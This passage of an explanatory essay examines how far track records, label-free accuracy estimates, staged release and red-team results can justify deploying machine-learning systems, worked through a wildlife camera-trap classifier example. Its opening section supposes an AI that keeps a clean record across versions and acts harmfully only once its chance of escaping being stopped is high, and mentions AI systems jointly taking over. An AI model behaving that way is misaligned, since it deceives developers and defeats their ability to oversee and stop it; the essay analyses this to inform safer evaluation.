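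Even steps that really are small can add up to a large one. Suppose a reviewer approves each new version of an agent as long as it misbehaves at most 10% more often than the version before. After 25 approved versions, the agent could be misbehaving almost eleven times as often as at the start. Comparing each version with the first, as well as with the one before it, would catch this.

Such comparisons would not catch an AI that waits for a good opportunity. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI's chance of getting away with some serious harm is 5% in the first version and rises by five percentage points with each new version. The AI attempts the harm only when that chance exceeds a threshold.

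| Threshold for acting | Versions with a clean record first | Chance of success when it first acts | Chance that people stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 15% | 85% |
| 50% | 10 | 55% | 45% |
| 90% | 18 | 95% | 5% |

In this example, the longest clean record comes before the worst failure. Smaller steps would barely help. If the chance rose by 2.5 points at a time, the most patient AI would have a clean record twice as long, and people would still have only a 7.5% chance of stopping it. However small the steps, their chance of stopping it could never reach 10%.

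The example assumes an AI that judges its chances perfectly and never makes mistakes. Real systems would surely make some, and different copies or versions might have different thresholds for acting, so some would probably act too early and warn developers. The protection this offers depends on whether developers treat the warning as evidence about the other copies or fix only the one they caught. Current models have misbehaved so clumsily that they seem far from this patient. But a patient model's record would contain no clumsy failures, so finding such failures in some models' records is no evidence about the models with clean records.

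A system can also fail suddenly without acting strategically, as the image classifiers did when the noise rose a little further. The researchers could have stopped at the next noise level and examined the results. The case for small steps assumes that AI developers will be able to do the same, and that a bad result will appear while they can still stop.

One way to preserve that possibility is never to let an AI reach a position where a single failure would be irreversible. In an earlier essay, *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith says he thinks it plausible, and worth working towards, that no single AI system should ever be able to take over the world by itself. If people also want to use highly capable AI throughout the economy, it is harder to ensure that a group of systems could never do so together, or that many systems misbehaving separately for similar reasons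 could never produce the same result. Tests of single agents would be especially weak evidence about those cases, because the same model can behave very differently when it works in a team.

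## Using a track record to decide on deployment

Most deployment decisions are less dangerous than these, because people can notice a failure and reverse the decision. Suppose the conservation agency wants to install a classifier at a sixth site. It has tested the classifier at five other sites and used no photographs from them to train or choose it.

### The claim and the record

The agency first has to decide what claim it needs the record to support. It plans to publish counts of each species, and its ecologists can use them only if the classifier gets at least 75% of the photographs right, so it needs a claim about level. Past shifts have usually supported claims about level less well than claims about rank, which would be enough if the agency were only choosing between two classifiers. A claim about residuals would mainly interest a researcher comparing training methods.

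The table sets out the record, with invented figures. Bobcats make up 20% of the photographs at every site.

| Site | Region | Season | All photographs (%) | Bobcats (%) | Other species (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valley | Summer | 84 | 76 | 86 |
| 2 | Valley | Summer | 81 | 69 | 84 |
| 3 | Valley | Autumn | 86 | 78 | 88 |
| 4 | Plain | Summer | 79 | 55 | 85 |
| 5 | Plain | Autumn | 85 | 73 | 88 |

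The average is 83% and the worst site scored 79%, so the classifier passed everywhere. But at site 4 it missed 45% of the bobcats, which barely affected the overall score because bobcats were rare. At a site with 60% bobcats and the same accuracy for each species, the overall score would be 67%.

The five sites also provide less evidence than five independent sites would. If results from the same region correlate at 0.5 and results from different regions are uncorrelated, the five sites estimate average accuracy about as precisely as 2.8 independent sites would.

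If accuracies follow a normal distribution, a sixth site of the same kind has about a 3% chance of scoring below 75%. A guess based only on five straight passes would be one in seven. Both figures assume that the sixth site is exchangeable with the others, so the agency should list the ways in which it might not be:

- The site is in a mountain forest with snow for four months of the year, and no earlier test included snow.
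- The camera is a newer model with a different infrared flash.
- Bobcats may be more common there.
- Lynx live in the forest, and the classifier has no category for them. If a tenth of the photographs show lynx, an accuracy of 83% on the rest becomes 75% overall.

The record helps with the bobcats, because the agency can use it to recalculate the overall score for a different mix of species. But the record has no evidence about snow, the new camera or lynx, and another summer test in the valley would not have added any.

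### Estimating accuracy without labels

The agency can learn more by leaving a camera at the site for a few weeks, which gives it thousands of unlabelled photographs. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use such data to estimate the line between ID and OOD accuracy. Two models agree on a photograph if they give the same answer, right or wrong, so measuring agreement takes no labels. On many shifts, the agreement between pairs of neural networks on new data rose linearly with their agreement on familiar data. This line had almost the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy. The method has five steps:

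1. Train several networks on the familiar data and measure each one's ID accuracy.
2. For every pair, measure how often the two networks agree on fresh familiar photographs and on the unlabelled new ones.
3. Convert the agreement rates to probits and fit a straight line through the pairs.
4. Check the fit. If the pairs are widely scattered, accuracy probably doesn't follow a line either, and the estimate is unreliable.
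5. If the fit is tight, put the classifier's ID accuracy into the formula for the line.

Suppose the agreement line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy has an ID probit of 1.28, so its estimated OOD probit is 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.3 = 0.73, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 77%.

A refined version also uses how often the classifier itself agrees with the other networks on the new data. For any two networks and a line with slope a,

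average OOD probit = probit(OOD agreement) + a × (average ID probit − probit(ID agreement))

where the averages are over the two networks' accuracies. The agency can measure everything on the right. Three networks give three such equations, which is enough to solve for the accuracy of each.

Baek and her co-authors do not explain why the two lines coincide, and the lines do not coincide for other kinds of model, such as random forests. The networks also have to differ enough from each other. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model reliably showed the pattern only if each copy started with a different random final layer.

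Another method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), needs only one classifier and its confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces it. If the classifier gets 90% of fresh familiar photographs right, the agency finds the level that its confidence exceeds on 90% of those photographs. The estimated accuracy at the new site is the share of new photographs on which its confidence exceeds the same level. If that share is 74%, the estimate is too close to the agency's pass mark to show whether the classifier would meet it.

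Baek and colleagues compared the refined agreement method with ATC. The errors below are average distances between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shift | R² of accuracy line | R² of agreement line | Error of agreement method | Error of ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
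| Camera traps | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tumour images | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The check in step 4 is useful because the agreement line fit poorly on the two shifts where the method did worst. Unfortunately for the agency, one of those shifts involved camera traps. An average error of five points is large when the pass mark is only eight points below the classifier's past average.

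No method of this kind can work on every shift. Garg and colleagues prove that even perfect knowledge of the familiar data and the new inputs is not enough to determine a classifier's accuracy on the new inputs. That also requires an assumption about the shift that is strong enough to determine the correct answers for those inputs.

For example, suppose a classifier labels animals on open ground as coyotes and animals in scrub as bobcats. At the familiar sites, the species are equally common, 90% of coyotes and 30% of bobcats are on open ground, and the classifier is 80% accurate. At a new site, the share of photographs showing open ground rises from 60% to 84%. If this is because coyotes now make up 90% of the animals (a label shift), accuracy rises to 88%. If each kind of ground has the same mix of species as before (a covariate shift), accuracy falls to 77%. The two cases look identical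 in unlabelled photographs that reveal only the background.

Models can also agree on a wrong answer. If every network relied on the background, they would still agree at a site where the two species had swapped habitats, so the estimate would be high even though most answers were wrong. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves more generally that when a group's answer depends only on features that all its models share, the same pattern of agreement can occur at any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

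### Where label-free estimates fail

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods of this kind on 29 unfamiliar datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it calculated the rank correlation between a method's estimates and the models' true accuracies, and called the method effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

| Dataset | What changes | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
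|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Remade test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| PACS | Style of picture | 0.71 | 0.91 | 5 |
| Satellite images | Region and year | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Worst-scoring group of patients | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |
| WILDS camera traps | Camera location | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
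| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 |

Nearly all the methods worked on CIFAR-10-C, but none worked on either collection of camera-trap images. Earlier papers had mostly relied on artificial corruptions like those in CIFAR-10-C.

Misleading cues caused some of the worst failures of label-free estimates. In CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, most of the blond people in the training data are women, and models confidently misjudge the hair colour of blond men. A method based on confidence will therefore overestimate accuracy. To check whether the failures came from testing on only part of a dataset, Yu and his co-authors repeated the test on each category of PACS separately, where there was no such cue. Five methods had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. A label-free estimate is therefore a weak check on a good track record, since the same misleading cue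 can inflate both.

The benchmark also tests only how well a method ranks models. A method that overestimated every model's score by 20 points would still have a correlation of 1, so even the strong results don't show that a method can accurately estimate a model's score.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) measures how far estimates of a model's performance are from its actual performance. For a skin lesion classifier applied to seven collections from other institutions, treating the classifier's confidence as its probability of being correct gave an average error of 20.8 points. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) reduced the error to 8.3 points, and a combination of several methods, mostly adjusted separately for each diagnosis, reduced it to 3.9. The paper uses different combinations for different tasks, so a hospital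 with a new task may see larger errors.

They recommend such estimates mainly when the equipment or site changes but the patients and the meaning of the labels don't. They advise a manual review or more labelling if the estimate is below the acceptable level, if different measures of confidence disagree, or if the mix of predicted classes looks unusual. Lynx alone could make the mix unusual at the sixth site.

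For a single site, the agency would do better to label a few hundred photographs than to rely on label-free estimates. Those estimates are more useful if it has 50 candidate sites and can label photographs from only five, because they suggest which sites to check first.

### Staged release and monitoring

Labels from October provide no evidence about snow. The agency can deal with this through a staged release, which splits the move into smaller shifts that each add one or two differences. It can then measure accuracy at each stage before going on.

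The agency needs a stopping rule before it sees any results. Suppose that at each step it labels 100 randomly chosen photographs of different animals and stops if the classifier gets fewer than 75 right. A classifier that is 83% accurate would fail by chance about 1.5% of the time, and one that is 65% accurate would fail about 98% of the time. One that is 70% accurate would pass about one time in six. If the agency repeated the test every week for 12 weeks, it would have a 17% chance of stopping the 83% classifier at some point, so long-term monitoring needs larger samples or a lower threshold.

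| Step | New difference | Correct out of 100 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| October, daylight | Forest and lynx | 82 | Continue |
| October, night | Infrared flash | 78 | Continue |
| December | Snow | 66 | Stop |

The classifier passed on October nights, but that result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 69% and 85%. If the agency had installed the classifier in December without these steps, it might have seen the same 66% but would not have known that snow was the likely cause.

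The agency can now limit how it uses the classifier. It will publish counts from the sixth site only for months without snow, and will leave out bobcats and lynx. Checking every photograph labeled as a bobcat would not be enough, because the classifier also labels many bobcats as something else. The December failure is now part of the track record, and it is more informative about the next mountain site than the five earlier passes.

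How much harm staging prevents depends on whether failures share a cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that snow will make the classifier fail at all of 50 mountain sites, and otherwise it works at all of them. If the agency installs it everywhere at once, the expected number of failures is ten. If the agency tries two sites first and stops when they fail, the expected number falls to 0.4. But if each site has an independent 20% chance of failing, success at two sites is no evidence about the other 48, and the agency should still expect about ten failures if it goes ahead everywhere.

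Traditional safety engineering requires the first car sold to be safe enough for the whole production run, with no later changes. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) doubt that anyone can show this in advance for systems that use machine learning. They would allow release once the expected level of safety is acceptable, provided that the developer can rely on feedback to reduce the remaining uncertainty quickly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes Bishop and colleagues' calculations as a way to support staged deployment, which limits early risk while safe operation builds confidence.

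The people exposed to the first stage bear the risk for everyone who comes later. The agency can correct a published count, but nobody can bring back animals killed under a hunting quota based on it. When early errors are irreversible, the system's output should have no effect during the first stage. For example, the agency could run the classifier without publishing its counts. This provides little evidence about harms that arise only when a system can act, and nobody can safely test what an AI will do when it first has a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

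### Updates and "proven in use"

After the failure in December, the agency might retrain the classifier on photographs of snow. Its track record would then be that of the old version, and retraining can make a model much worse, as it did with BioCLIP 2. Safety engineers have long had to decide when a track record justifies using other kinds of software. Standards such as IEC 61508 allow an argument from past operation, called "proven in use", if the earlier conditions were the same as the new ones or close enough.

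*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) points out that these standards don't specify how much weight such an argument should carry alongside new evidence, and criticises the common practice of either reusing all the old evidence or discarding it. The paper works out an approach between these two for a self-driving car that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer. The target is at most one failure in 1,000 scenarios. Before any testing, the assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter.

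After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the car meets the summer target. A record of 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%, and more winter driving adds little. The winter record replaces about 120 summer scenarios.

That exchange rate is specific to this example and depends on the car moving from harder conditions to easier ones. The agency's classifier moved the other way, from summer and autumn to snow, and it would be hard to justify 90% confidence that snow is no worse.

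The calculation covers changes in the car's surroundings but not in the car itself. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies similar reasoning to new versions of a vehicle, using the assessor's prior beliefs about how the old and new failure rates are related. Those beliefs need support from evidence other than the old version's record.

With a classifier, the agency can check an update more directly by running both versions on the same photographs. Their accuracies can't differ by more than the share of photographs on which they give different answers. Suppose the old version was 82% accurate on a set of photographs and the new one changes 4% of the answers. The agency then knows, without labelling any more photographs, that the new version's accuracy on that set is between 78% and 86%. If the new version changes 30% of the answers, the old result is almost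 useless and the agency has to measure accuracy again.

The comparison is fair only on photographs that neither version trained on. An agency that retrains on everything it has labelled has no such photographs left, so it should permanently keep some from every site out of training.

This check is much weaker for rare failures. Suppose an AI agent wrongly deletes a record in one in 10,000 tasks. An update that changes its behaviour on only 1% of tasks could make that mistake a hundred times as common.

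### What a test result can support

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines what a clean result shows about rare failures like this. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. For a test result to support a claim about deployment, Kaur requires three conditions:

- Statistical sufficiency: the test is large enough to tell a safe model from an unsafe one.
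- Distributional validity: the test inputs represent those the model will meet in use.
- Structural generalization: the good behaviour extends beyond the particular inputs in the test.

Kaur works out the statistical condition exactly by comparing two hypotheses, for example that a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. After n prompts without misbehaviour, the odds in favour of the worse hypothesis shrink by a factor of

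((1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.005))^n

Suppose a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used test AdvBench, multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.07, which cuts them about fourteenfold. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. When the lower rate is half the higher one, halving the odds takes 138 prompts without a failure if the higher rate is 1%, but 138,629 if it is one in 100,000.

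Skilled testers can get more evidence from fewer attempts. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall by only a third. A developer can estimate the 90% figure by running the campaign against a model known to be unsafe, but according to Kaur, almost no developers report such a figure.

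Adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't help with the other two conditions. Kaur compared two sets of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a test of attacks should look unlike ordinary use. Real attacks would be a better comparison, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. To check structural generalization, Kaur recommends rewording the same requests and trying kinds of attack the test left out.

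The agency's classifier could fail to meet the same conditions. Snow was a problem of distributional validity, and relying on the background would be a problem of structural generalization. Labelling more autumn photographs would have solved neither. Kaur acknowledges that a clean test result puts no upper bound on the rate of harm in deployment without an assumption linking the two.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, want institutions to state such assumptions openly. They propose that regulators require an explicit statement of which tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions the evidence covers, along with evidence that connects the tests to that scope. The proposal concerns systems that affect people's rights or opportunities, so it would apply to a hospital's sepsis model but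 probably not to a wildlife classifier.

Under the proposal, an institution would set out its evidence in a document called a Validity Case. It would also list the changes that require new tests, such as a new model or patient population, and name who can suspend use. If the evidence supported only a limited use, the institution could use the system only in that way. If an important assumption turned out to be false, the institution would have to suspend the affected uses and reconsider past decisions.

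One study they cite illustrates why the limits should cover how people use a system. In a trial with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios, people who consulted language models identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their usual resources, although the models did well when tested alone. The models' scores were therefore poor evidence of how well people would do using them.

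Mukundan and colleagues would also require suppliers to document what their systems can do in general, and users such as hospitals to show that this applies to their own patients and procedures. The results for Epic's second sepsis model support this division of responsibility, since a cut-off that suited Emory would have missed many more cases at Michigan.

The hardest question is how wide to draw the limits. They have to extend beyond the hospitals that have already tested a model, or its track record can't help any new hospital, but they must also exclude some hospitals to restrict anything. Mukundan and colleagues set no general threshold and leave the assessor to weigh how severe errors would be, whether people could reverse them and what alternatives exist. They also warn that a completed form is no assurance in itself, and say that researchers still need to test whether the procedure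 leads to better decisions.
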